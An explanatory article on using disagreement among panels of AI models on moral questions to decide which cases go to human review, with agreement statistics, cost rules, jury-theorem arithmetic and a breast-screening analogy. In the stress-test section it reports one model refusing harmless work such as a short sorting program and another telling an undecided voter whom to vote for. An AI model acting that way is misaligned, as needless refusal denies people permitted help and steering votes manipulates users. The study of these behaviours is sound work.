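# Disagreement among AI systems on moral questions as a signal for human deliberation

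## What a panel of AI moral judges is and how its disagreement is measured

A panel of AI moral judges is a set of AI systems that all receive the same moral question so that people can compare their answers. The judges are usually large language models, the programs behind chatbots. When the judges disagree, the question may be hard in a way that people should think through for themselves. The disagreement may also mean very little, if the question was unclear or one model made a mistake.

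In an invented example, a patient tests positive for a serious genetic disease and forbids the doctor to tell the patient's sister, who may carry it too. Five models from five developers are asked, in the same words, whether the doctor may warn the sister anyway. Three answer that warning her is acceptable, and two answer that it is unacceptable.

These five form a model panel, a panel of different models, and their split is a between-model disagreement. The other common arrangement is a persona panel, in which one model answers several times under different instructions: once as a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their results), once as a defender of patients' rights, once as the sister. A split among personas comes partly from the instructions, since a model told to speak for patients' rights will probably favor silence. A persona panel is therefore better at laying out considerations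 than at showing that a question is hard. Its usefulness also depends on how far a prompt can really shift a model's moral outlook. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that only 13 examined this.

### Verdicts and rationales

A judge's verdict is the answer it gives, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and its rationale is the reasons it states. In the invented case, one of the two models that favour silence might cite the patient's right to control private information. The other might cite the consequence that patients who fear exposure will stop taking genetic tests. Their verdicts match, but they could differ if the details changed, for instance if nobody else would ever hear of the disclosure.

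Researchers asked models for verdicts in 68 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, but asked for justifications in only 33. A short prompt can get both. The prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tells the model to act as an impartial evaluator, mark the main actor's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and then explain why.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing verdicts alone can miss differences in reasons. People and seven models judged 500 short moral cases, and for most of the cases both chose their reasons from fixed lists. In one case, a driver says the duty to pay cash at a toll booth does not apply because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models reacted to the theft and marked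 it as morally wrong.

Stated reasons need careful handling because they may not be what produced a model's verdict, and because they change more easily than verdicts do. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, with and without the setting that lets a model reason before it answers. Turning the setting on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9% to 19%. Some of that gap arises because the models chose among six labels for the theory but only two verdicts.

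### Why a panel splits

A 3–2 split on the sister's case could have at least six causes. One is chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can give a different verdict when asked again. Another is wording. "Warn the sister" and "break the patient's confidence" describe the same act but favor opposite verdicts. Both causes produce within-model variation, where one model gives different verdicts on the same case.

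On recent models this variation looks fairly small. Each model in Madur's study answered every scenario three times, and no model's verdict varied on more than 7 of the 100. However, three of the five models ran with their randomness set to zero, which understates the variation. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and no model changed its verdict on more than one of them under either setting. Still, the five models disagreed on only 21 scenarios. If the scenarios where verdicts varied are among those 21, chance could explain a fair part of the disagreement.

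Missing facts can also cause problems. The case doesn't say whether early treatment helps. If one model assumes that it does and another assumes that nothing can be done, they are answering different questions. The panel may also lack context that no model could guess, such as the sister having told the family years ago that she never wanted to know. A careful adviser would ask, but Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether models can tell when they need more information.

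Answers can also differ because one contains a plain mistake, such as overlooking the patient's refusal. Value conflict remains even when everyone has the same facts and has read the case correctly. For example, one answer ranks the patient's confidentiality above the sister's health, and another does the reverse. A count of verdicts looks the same in all six situations, so telling them apart takes further tests.

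### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest measure counts the pairs of models that gave the same verdict. Five models make ten pairs, so a 5–0 split scores 10 out of 10. In a 4–1 split, the four models in the majority make six agreeing pairs and the dissenter makes none, so the score is 6. In a 3–2 split, the majority makes three agreeing pairs and the minority makes one, so the score is 4, the lowest possible for five models on a two-way question.

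The average score on Madur's 21 disputed scenarios was 5.4 with reasoning off. If every model gave a usable verdict, that average is possible only if 15 scenarios split 4–1 and 6 split 3–2, so most of the disputes consisted of one model disagreeing with the other four. This matters to anyone who plans to treat every split alike.

Pair counts make no allowance for luck. Two models that condemn nearly everything will agree nearly always, whatever the cases are about. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

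kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models agree on 80% of a set of questions, and each answers "wrong" 70% of the time. By chance, both would answer "wrong" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and "not wrong" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for an expected agreement of 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the models achieve roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. According to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means agreement worse than chance.

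Correcting for chance can make agreement look much lower. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the better action in 100 everyday dilemmas. Pairs of them agreed about two thirds of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.3 and 0.4.

Kappa can also mislead by being low when raters almost always agree. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports two raters who agreed on 98 of 100 items but had a kappa of zero. One rater answered yes to all 100 items and the other to 98. Two raters who say yes that often would be expected to agree on 98% of items by chance, which is why their kappa was zero. Studies should therefore report the raw percentage of agreement alongside kappa.

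Kappa also can't measure disagreement on the sister's case alone, because it describes how far two judges agree over a whole set of questions. A hospital deciding whether to send this one question to its ethics committee can use only the pair count or a similar measure.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of judges and allows for missing answers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With reasoning off, alpha was 0.78 across all 100 of Madur's scenarios and 0.08 on the 21 disputed ones. Much of that drop comes from selecting only disputed scenarios, so the low figure doesn't show that the panel was guessing. Without the unanimous questions, at most 6 of the 10 pairs of judges can agree on any question, so observed disagreement is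 at least 0.4. Chance disagreement on a two-way question is about 0.5 at most, so alpha cannot rise much above 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Madur acknowledges that the contrast is partly built in.

Rationales need a different measure, because one judge may cite several principles. Jaccard overlap divides the number of principles both judges cite by the number at least one cites. If one judge cites harm and honesty and another cites harm and promise-keeping, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

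Machidon and colleagues used it to compare three leading models with one another and with people:

| Comparison | Same verdict | Overlap of principles, everyday cases | Overlap of principles, duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models with one another | 91% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| People with one another | 88% | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across a row, because two judges can match on a two-way verdict far more easily than on a selection from ten principles. The top row therefore doesn't establish that the models agree much less on reasons than on verdicts. The models' stated reasons resembled one another more than people's did. The overlap between people and models, which here includes the four smaller models in the study, was lower still, at 0.35 and 0.24. The human data are limited, with three annotators per case from a pool of five,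 all of broadly Central European background.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists used disagreement among programs to guide learning long before chatbots were asked moral questions. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trained a "committee" of simple learning programs on the same examples, then looked for a new input that split the committee evenly between two classifications. A "teacher" who knew the right answer labelled that input, and the committee trained again with the answer added. An even split makes the best question because either answer eliminates about half of the remaining candidate rules, much as asking about the midpoint does when guessing a secret number. In the paper's two toy problems, error fell exponentially with the number of questions, and far more slowly when the questions were chosen at random.

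Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used groups of neural networks to estimate how unsure a system should be. They trained a handful of networks (five is the default) on the same data from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Engineers already knew that such averaging improves accuracy. The ensembles also showed more uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data.

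Both methods are based on the assumption that a right answer exists, and the committee method also on the assumption that someone can supply it on request. Nobody can do that in the sister's case. An ethics committee or a court can decide what the doctor does, but informed people may still disagree about whether it chose well.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, abandoned the assumption of a single right answer. They studied annotators who labeled data for training software by naming the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. They called disagreement among annotators "not noise but signal", although the usual practice was to treat it as a sign of poor work. Their annotators all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on the wartime use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were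 scarce, which suggests the same relation without stating it. The researchers could tell from this disagreement that the second sentence was unclear.

Aroyo and Welty also allowed for more ordinary explanations, such as a vague category or a careless worker. They found that stricter instructions removed disagreement without making the labels any better. Rewording a moral question until the whole panel agrees could have the same effect. The debate continues in data labelling. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that common statistical methods treat cultural differences as random error.

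### Why it matters now, and four views

People now take moral questions to language models. Snoswell and colleagues cite a healthcare chatbot that advises on end-of-life decisions and an assistant that helps with ethical trouble at work. Models also act without a person guiding each step. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe systems that run code, use tools and deal with one another in this way. A doctor who consults a panel about the sister can read both sides before deciding, but a program that handles the clinic's letters may send or withhold one before anyone notices there is a question. If disagreement among models can provide a reliable and easily obtained sign that a case needs human thought, it would be very useful here.

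There are four main views on what to do with a panel's answers. One is to escalate the question to people when the panel splits. Another is to combine the answers into a single judgement, with a rule for how much each should count. A third is that the panel is best used to show people the strongest opposing arguments and leave the verdict to them. The fourth, held by sceptics, is to give the pattern of agreement little weight, because models can share the same mistaken answer.

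## The case for sending disputed questions to people

A hospital ethics committee that meets twice a month cannot discuss every case that raises a moral question. If software drafts verdicts on a thousand cases, the committee needs a way to choose which ones to read. Supporters of escalation would choose the cases on which a panel of models disagrees. Asking five models costs little, and anyone can spot a disagreement without knowing the right answer.

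Sending disputed questions to people makes sense if the automatic verdict is wrong noticeably more often when the models split than when they agree, even if the models are not wise.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose the hospital would otherwise act on the majority verdict. It should escalate a case when

chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of the error > cost of review

Suppose a panel judges 1,000 cases. It is unanimous on 800 and wrong on 3% of them, or 24 cases. It splits on the other 200, and the majority is wrong on 30% of them, or 60 cases. Suppose also that each review counts as a loss of 1 unit, each error counts as a loss of 10, and, for now, the reviewers are always right.

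| Policy | Cost of review | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| Review 200 cases at random | 200 | about 672 | about 872 |
| Review the 200 split cases | 200 | 240 | 440 |
| Review all 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

At these prices, a review pays for itself when the chance of error is above 10%. The average across all 1,000 cases is 8.4%, so a hospital that couldn't tell the cases apart would do best to review none, and reviewing 200 at random would be slightly worse. The splits separate cases with a 30% chance of error from cases with a 3% chance, and reviewing only the first group cuts the total cost nearly in half.

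Reviewing only the split cases leaves the 24 errors in the unanimous cases uncorrected. Whether that is tolerable depends on the stakes. If each error cost 50 units instead of 10, reviewing only the split cases would cost 1,400 units in total, while reviewing everything would still cost 1,000. For grave decisions, agreement among the models may not justify skipping the review.

The assumption about reviewers matters just as much. If they decide 20% of the split cases wrongly, their 40 errors account for 400 of a total of 840, which is the same total as automating everything.

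*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a version of the rule for a single model. If the model is right with probability p, acting on its answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error, and escalating costs one review. The model should therefore escalate whenever p is below 1 − (cost of review / cost of error), which is 90% with the prices above. The proof assumes that the model's estimate of p is correct. If the estimate is consistently too high or too low, the expected cost grows with the size of the bias.

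In their setup, the correct answer is the one the human would have given, so the reviewer is right by definition. In the case of the patient who forbids the doctor to warn a sister, a "wrong" verdict could mean one that conflicts with hospital policy, with what the committee would conclude after discussion, or with what morality requires. The rule works with any of these standards, but someone has to choose one before anyone can estimate an error rate. A separate reason for escalation is that a question that divides people may deserve a human decision however accurate the models are.

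### Why not ask one model how sure it is?

A hospital could do without a panel if a single model escalated the right cases to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether crowd workers called a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, saw that prediction again, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind, so they could compare how readily the models escalated when given the same information.

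The models differed widely in how often they escalated at a given stated accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still escalated half the time at 91%. When the models weren't given an accuracy figure, their implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66% of 304 comparisons.

These results come from practical predictions. The study also included dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a driverless car should save. It used them only as a side check, because ethical dilemmas are not a typical task for such software. Content filters kept both GPT-5 models out of that part.

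Training can fix part of the problem. The researchers taught a small model to write out the cost calculation before deciding, and it then made the lower-cost choice essentially every time, even on a type of task it had not trained on. However, it relied on an accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. The hard part of deciding whether to escalate is therefore estimating the chance of error, since the arithmetic is easy once that is known. The argument for a panel is that other models can help estimate that chance from outside.

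### What other models add on questions of fact

On factual questions, researchers can check this argument against an answer key. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and then ran the answer through a second model. They recorded the probability the second model assigned to the words of the answer and treated a low probability as surprise. They wanted to catch confident errors, where the first model is wrong but shows no sign of doubt.

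Each warning sign's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not need to be much stronger than the first on this exam, and a model of similar size from another family worked at least as well.

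They also had the second model answer the question itself and checked whether the two answers matched, which is closer to what a panel does. This scored 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on grade-school math problems, averaged over pairs of models with clearly different accuracy. Asking the second model whether the first answer was correct was far less informative, scoring only 0.52 on MMLU.

The seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the exact figures may not hold for the leading systems of 2026. The way the method failed probably matters more. On trivia questions, the method scored 0.42, worse than chance, for one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal disappears when the second model shares the first one's weaknesses.

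Some of the disagreement in any panel of models is just one model varying from one attempt to the next. To remove this variation, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, asked five models from five developers the same questions repeatedly. For each model, they measured how similar its answers were to one another and subtracted how similar those answers were to the other models' answers. The difference measures disagreement between models with the variation within each model taken out.

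Comparing answers across models proved most useful where a single model looked most reliable. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, the wrong ones showed significantly more disagreement with other models than the right ones did. Taking two answers from each of five models, instead of ten from one, raised the score by 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. The advantage also appeared with larger models on short factual questions, where GPT-4o's score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.58.

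The gains depended heavily on the kind of task. Disagreement worked best in translation and reading comprehension, where correct answers resemble one another and wrong ones vary. It worked poorly in summarizing news articles, because models can write different summaries that are all good. Moral questions may be more like summarization. If both verdicts in the sister's case are defensible, the five models can split 3–2 without any of them having made a mistake.

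### A stress test of written rules

In the largest study of disagreement on questions of value, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which leading models diverge. Instead of using an answer key, they checked whether these requests exposed faults in the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. They connect their approach to the "committee" of learning programs that Seung and colleagues described in 1992.

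The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. One request is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. The models also wrote versions in which the user strongly favors one side. Of more than 410,000 requests, the researchers identified about 300,000 that were distinct enough from one another to draw different behavior.

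Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, running from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and matched every answer to a point on each scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores on each scale, a measure of their spread, and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests, with some favoring a value that others opposed.

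The next step used OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three models, each from a different developer, read the whole document and graded the answers of the five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if a majority of the graders marked it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below describes a random sample of 1,000 requests.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | All requests | Requests that divided all twelve models | Requests that divided the OpenAI models |
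|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five failed on 0.7% of requests in the band with the least disagreement and 9.7% in the band with the most.

The bottom row matters most to the argument. If the models gave very different answers and the rules were clear, at least one answer should comply. When every answer fails, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. A reviewer would have to read about 91 random requests to find one such case, but only about 20 that divided the OpenAI models, or about 10 from the most divided band. By the escalation rule, that is a large reduction in reading. But on about 95% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one of the five complied, so disagreement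 alone is weak evidence that the rules conflict.

### Even splits and lone outliers

Zhang and colleagues read some of the disputed requests closely and found that where models took opposing sides, the specification often contained a conflict. OpenAI's rules required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm. For a request that is risky but has legitimate research uses, refusing breaks the first rule and helping breaks the second. Models may disagree on such requests because they received different signals during training about which rule should take priority.

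If eleven models trained by four companies converge on an answer and a twelfth does not, the request was probably clear enough, and the problem more likely lies with the twelfth model. The researchers called an answer an outlier if it differed by at least 4 points from at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 produced the most outliers, and in one case it told an undecided voter to choose a particular presidential candidate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the second most, for the opposite reason. It tended to refuse requests that most models treated as harmless, and it would not simply write a short sorting program for a student with an assignment due.

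A hospital could use this distinction to decide whom to alert, sending even splits to the ethics committee and lone dissents first to whoever maintains the software. This would leave the committee with much less to read, because most of the disputes in Madur's panel were one model against four. But someone still has to read the lone dissenter's reasons, since they sometimes include a fact that the other models leave out, such as the patient's refusal.

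The standard deviation alone can't make this distinction. If five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, it is about 2.0, and if they score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, it is 1.6. Both are above 1.5, the researchers' cutoff for high disagreement, so a panel has to look at the pattern of answers as well as the size of the spread. The link between even splits and unclear rules comes from selected examples, and the study doesn't count how often it holds.

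### How much the stress test supports

The result depends on three graders that were themselves language models and often disagreed. Pairs of graders gave the same ruling 68% to 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges after correcting for chance, was 0.42, which is only moderate. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36%. Because of these disagreements, the failure rate depends heavily on the voting rule. In the most divided band, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if a single grader's objection was enough. Since the percentages vary this much, the upward trend is more trustworthy than any one of them.

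Zhang and colleagues traced most of the graders' disputes to different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the resulting outline because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. If they are right, the low kappa is further evidence that the rules are unclear, though it also makes the grades less reliable.

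Zhang and colleagues note in their summary that they drew the values from Claude's conversations and used mostly Claude models to measure the disagreement. They also accept that models can diverge for reasons unrelated to the specification, including their pretraining data.

A bigger gap in the evidence for moral escalation is that no person judged which of the stress test's requests were morally difficult. Models can disagree because the written rules are defective, even when the moral question is easy. Two graders disagreed over whether a general explanation of how banks assess loans needs a disclaimer about financial advice, which an editor could settle with one sentence. Models can also agree on a hard question. If a rule forbade doctors to disclose any result without consent, all five models would give the same clear answer in the sister's case, but the question would be as hard as ever.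 The stress test is therefore good evidence for sending splits to the people who write the rules, but much weaker evidence for sending them to an ethics committee.

The form of the question can create splits too. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were one of these two. A 3–2 split on a forced yes-or-no question could therefore come from five models that would all rather have said "depends". A panel should offer that option, although it will not always help, since a model that answers "depends" to every question is no more useful than one that escalates every question.

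### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast screening, where the correct answer usually becomes known later, has used disagreement to direct expert attention for decades. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides.

Radiology Monthly's *Double Reading Improves Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) summarizes a study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%. After arbitration, the recall rate was 4.08%, or about 5,400 fewer women than the first reader would have recalled. Of the 7,055 cancers, the second reader caught 627 that the first had missed. Arbitrating the disagreements thus found more cancers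 while sending fewer women for tests, which is what supporters of escalation hope for. However, the extra cancers tended to be smaller and of lower grade, and some might never have caused harm.

Most disagreements are still false alarms. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted 128 cancers in 5,635 arbitrations at an English screening service. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, found 40 among 815 women in Northern Ireland whose readers had disagreed. Arbitration is worthwhile at these rates because missing a cancer does far more harm than taking another look.

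In Norwegian breast screening, women whose scans divided the two radiologists were at higher risk of cancer, but most cancers found between screenings were in women both radiologists had cleared. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years. Of the cancers found at screening, 23% were in women whose scans the radiologists had disagreed about. By the study's counts, roughly 19 in every 1,000 such disagreements led to a cancer diagnosis at screening. Among women both radiologists had cleared, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 had a cancer found before the next screening. But this group was far larger, and it accounted for 81% of the 911 cancers found between screenings. Another 117 of the 911 were in women whose scans the radiologists had discussed and dismissed.

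The readers also need to work independently. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England, where some centers let the second reader see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 39% of the time without seeing that decision and 33% of the time after seeing it. If seeing the decision kept the second reader from disagreeing, the case did not go to arbitration. Centers differ in other ways that may explain part of the gap, but the result still supports collecting every model's verdict before any model on a panel sees another's.

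Screening programs have begun to test a machine as one of the two readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, reran past scans from two London centers with a Google system in place of the second reader and had 22 human readers arbitrate. Overall accuracy was no worse than with two people. At the center that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose 142%, from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time still fell an estimated 36%, because the machine did half of the routine readings. In a related study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, arbitration readings rose 60% and total reading time fell 32%.

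The London arbiters rejected many of the machine's false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or went on to develop it. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases. The machine had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. In the other 48, it had marked at least one cancer correctly, and two people decided against the machine.

The analogy with moral questions holds for the practical side of escalation. In both cases, disagreement can direct scarce attention well even if most disagreements reveal no problem, the judges must answer separately, and a more sensitive judge creates more work for the arbiters. The analogy fails when it comes to checking whether the system works. A biopsy or a later diagnosis shows which reader was right, and screening programs can use those results to decide how many arbitrations are worth paying for. In the sister's case,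 the doctor may learn whether the sister was ill and whether the patient felt betrayed, but neither fact settles whether the warning was right.

No deployed system seems to escalate cases because models disagreed on a moral question, or at least no developer has publicly described one. There are therefore no measured rates to compare with the 3% and 30% in the invented example. To measure its own rates, a hospital could give its committee a mix of split and unanimous cases, hide the models' verdicts, and count how often the committee reached a different conclusion in each group.

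## The case for combining the judgements into one

A statistician might respond to a split among models by combining their answers, where supporters of escalation would ask a person. The statistician's reasoning is that each model's answer is partly noise or reflects only part of the problem, so a good rule for combining several answers should do better than any one model. A 3–2 split still produces a combined answer, but with lower confidence.

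### Condorcet's theorem with five judges

The classic argument for combining verdicts is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose each of five judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right. The chance that three particular judges are right and the other two wrong is 0.7³ × 0.3², and there are ten ways to pick the three. The whole calculation is:

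- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is about 0.84, so the majority is right 14 percentage points more often than any single judge. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the sum is about 0.32, and the majority is right less often than any one of them. Adding judges of the same accuracy moves the first figure toward 1 and the second toward 0.

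The theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, which philosophers dispute for moral questions, and that the judges are right more often than chance. Five models that all undervalue privacy could be right 40% of the time on confidentiality cases, and a hospital could not detect this without an answer key.

The third assumption, that errors are independent, is false for language models, though how much this matters varies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models tended to pick the same wrong option. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors are correlated, some error remains no matter how large the committee is. But voting can still help when errors are partly independent. In *Measuring Public Participation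 in Local Government* (2026), one model was used in three ways to classify speakers at council meetings, and the majority vote reached 87.7%, better than any of the three alone.

### How much the margin matters

Reporting only the majority verdict discards the vote count, which is also evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the vote, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote is 8–6, the chance falls to 84.5%.

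The reason is that opposing votes cancel. With equally accurate judges, the odds that the majority is right are (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power of the margin, where p is each judge's accuracy. An 8–6 vote has a margin of two, so the odds are (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. The same formula gives these figures for the panel of five:

| Vote | How often it happens | Chance the majority is right |
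|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% |

When the vote is 3–2, the majority is no more reliable than a single judge. Under the hospital example's assumptions, a review is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the committee should review the 3–2 cases and leave the 4–1 cases to the AI systems. Combining votes is therefore compatible with escalating cases, and the calculation provides a threshold for escalation. Without that threshold, escalating every disagreement would send the committee 83% of all cases.

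Dissent would be an even worse signal with a larger panel, because some dissent becomes nearly certain as a panel grows, even if its members are very reliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of them.

### Weighting models by their reliability

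Real judges differ in quality, and some are harsher than others. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a method that accounts for both. They took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o-mini summarize each neutrally. Several models then scored the narrator's behavior from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism and common sense.

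The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label under each heading, acceptable or unacceptable. Every model gets two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1. One describes the scores that the model tends to give acceptable behavior, and the other the scores it tends to give unacceptable behavior. Since nobody knows the labels or the curves, the method estimates both by expectation maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps:

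1. Using the current curves, calculate the probability that each dilemma's hidden label is "acceptable".
2. Using those probabilities as weights, recalculate the average and spread of each model's two curves.

The procedure starts from the guess that every model's scores average 0.8 for acceptable behavior and 0.2 for unacceptable behavior, and it stops when the estimates converge. A model has the most influence when its score curves for the two kinds of behavior are narrow and far apart.

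The fitted curves show why this can beat a plain average. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55 on behavior the method labeled acceptable and 0.27 on the rest, while GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores, averaging 0.66 and 0.42. Suppose both give a dilemma 0.5. That score is about 2.7 times as likely from GPT-3.5 if the behavior is acceptable, but about 1.6 times as likely from GPT-4o-mini if the behavior is unacceptable. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives odds of about 1.65 to 1, or a 62% probability, that the behavior is acceptable, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. The multiplication assumes independent errors, as Condorcet's theorem does.

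Yuan and colleagues used an F1 score, on which 100 is a perfect match, to measure how well each model's verdicts matched the combined ones. In a panel of four models, GPT-4o-mini scored between 78 and 89, depending on the heading. Llama 2 13B, an older open model, scored only 38 on deontology and 42 on utilitarianism.

They then adjusted the outlier, Llama 2. They copied the numbers that represent the word "deontology" in the model and trained the copy to move the model's scores toward the combined ones, with a penalty for drifting far from the original meaning. They did the same for "utilitarianism" and left the rest of the model unchanged, apart from adding a small output layer. The match with the combined scores rose from 38 to 59 on deontology and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. When they added a fifth model to the panel, the gains shrank to about 6 points each.

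With a panel of four Llama models, which agreed poorly, the adjustment made the match slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues give their method too much credit when they take this as a sign that it "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists", because the first stage still produced a combined verdict on every dilemma. Only the attempt to train a model toward those verdicts failed, and a hospital that used the first stage alone would not have had that failure as a warning.

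Their robustness test is more convincing. They added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, its extreme scores pulled the result so strongly that the fake model matched the combined verdicts better than any real model did. Under the weighted method, it matched them worst on most headings, and the real models' F1 scores moved by less than 0.1. The study did not similarly test ordinary majority voting, where a random judge has only one vote.

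### The dissenter who is right

A judge that scores at random deserves little weight, but a judge can also disagree with the others because it detects something they miss. Suppose four models tend to overlook a patient's refusal when it comes late in a long case, and the fifth always catches it. The hidden labels will match the four models' judgements. The fifth model will then have given low scores to dilemmas that the method labels acceptable, so its two curves will move closer together and its scores will count for less. If it disagreed with the others on most dilemmas, its curves could switch places, and its approval would count as evidence against an action. Adjusting the fifth model toward the consensus would train it to overlook late refusals too.

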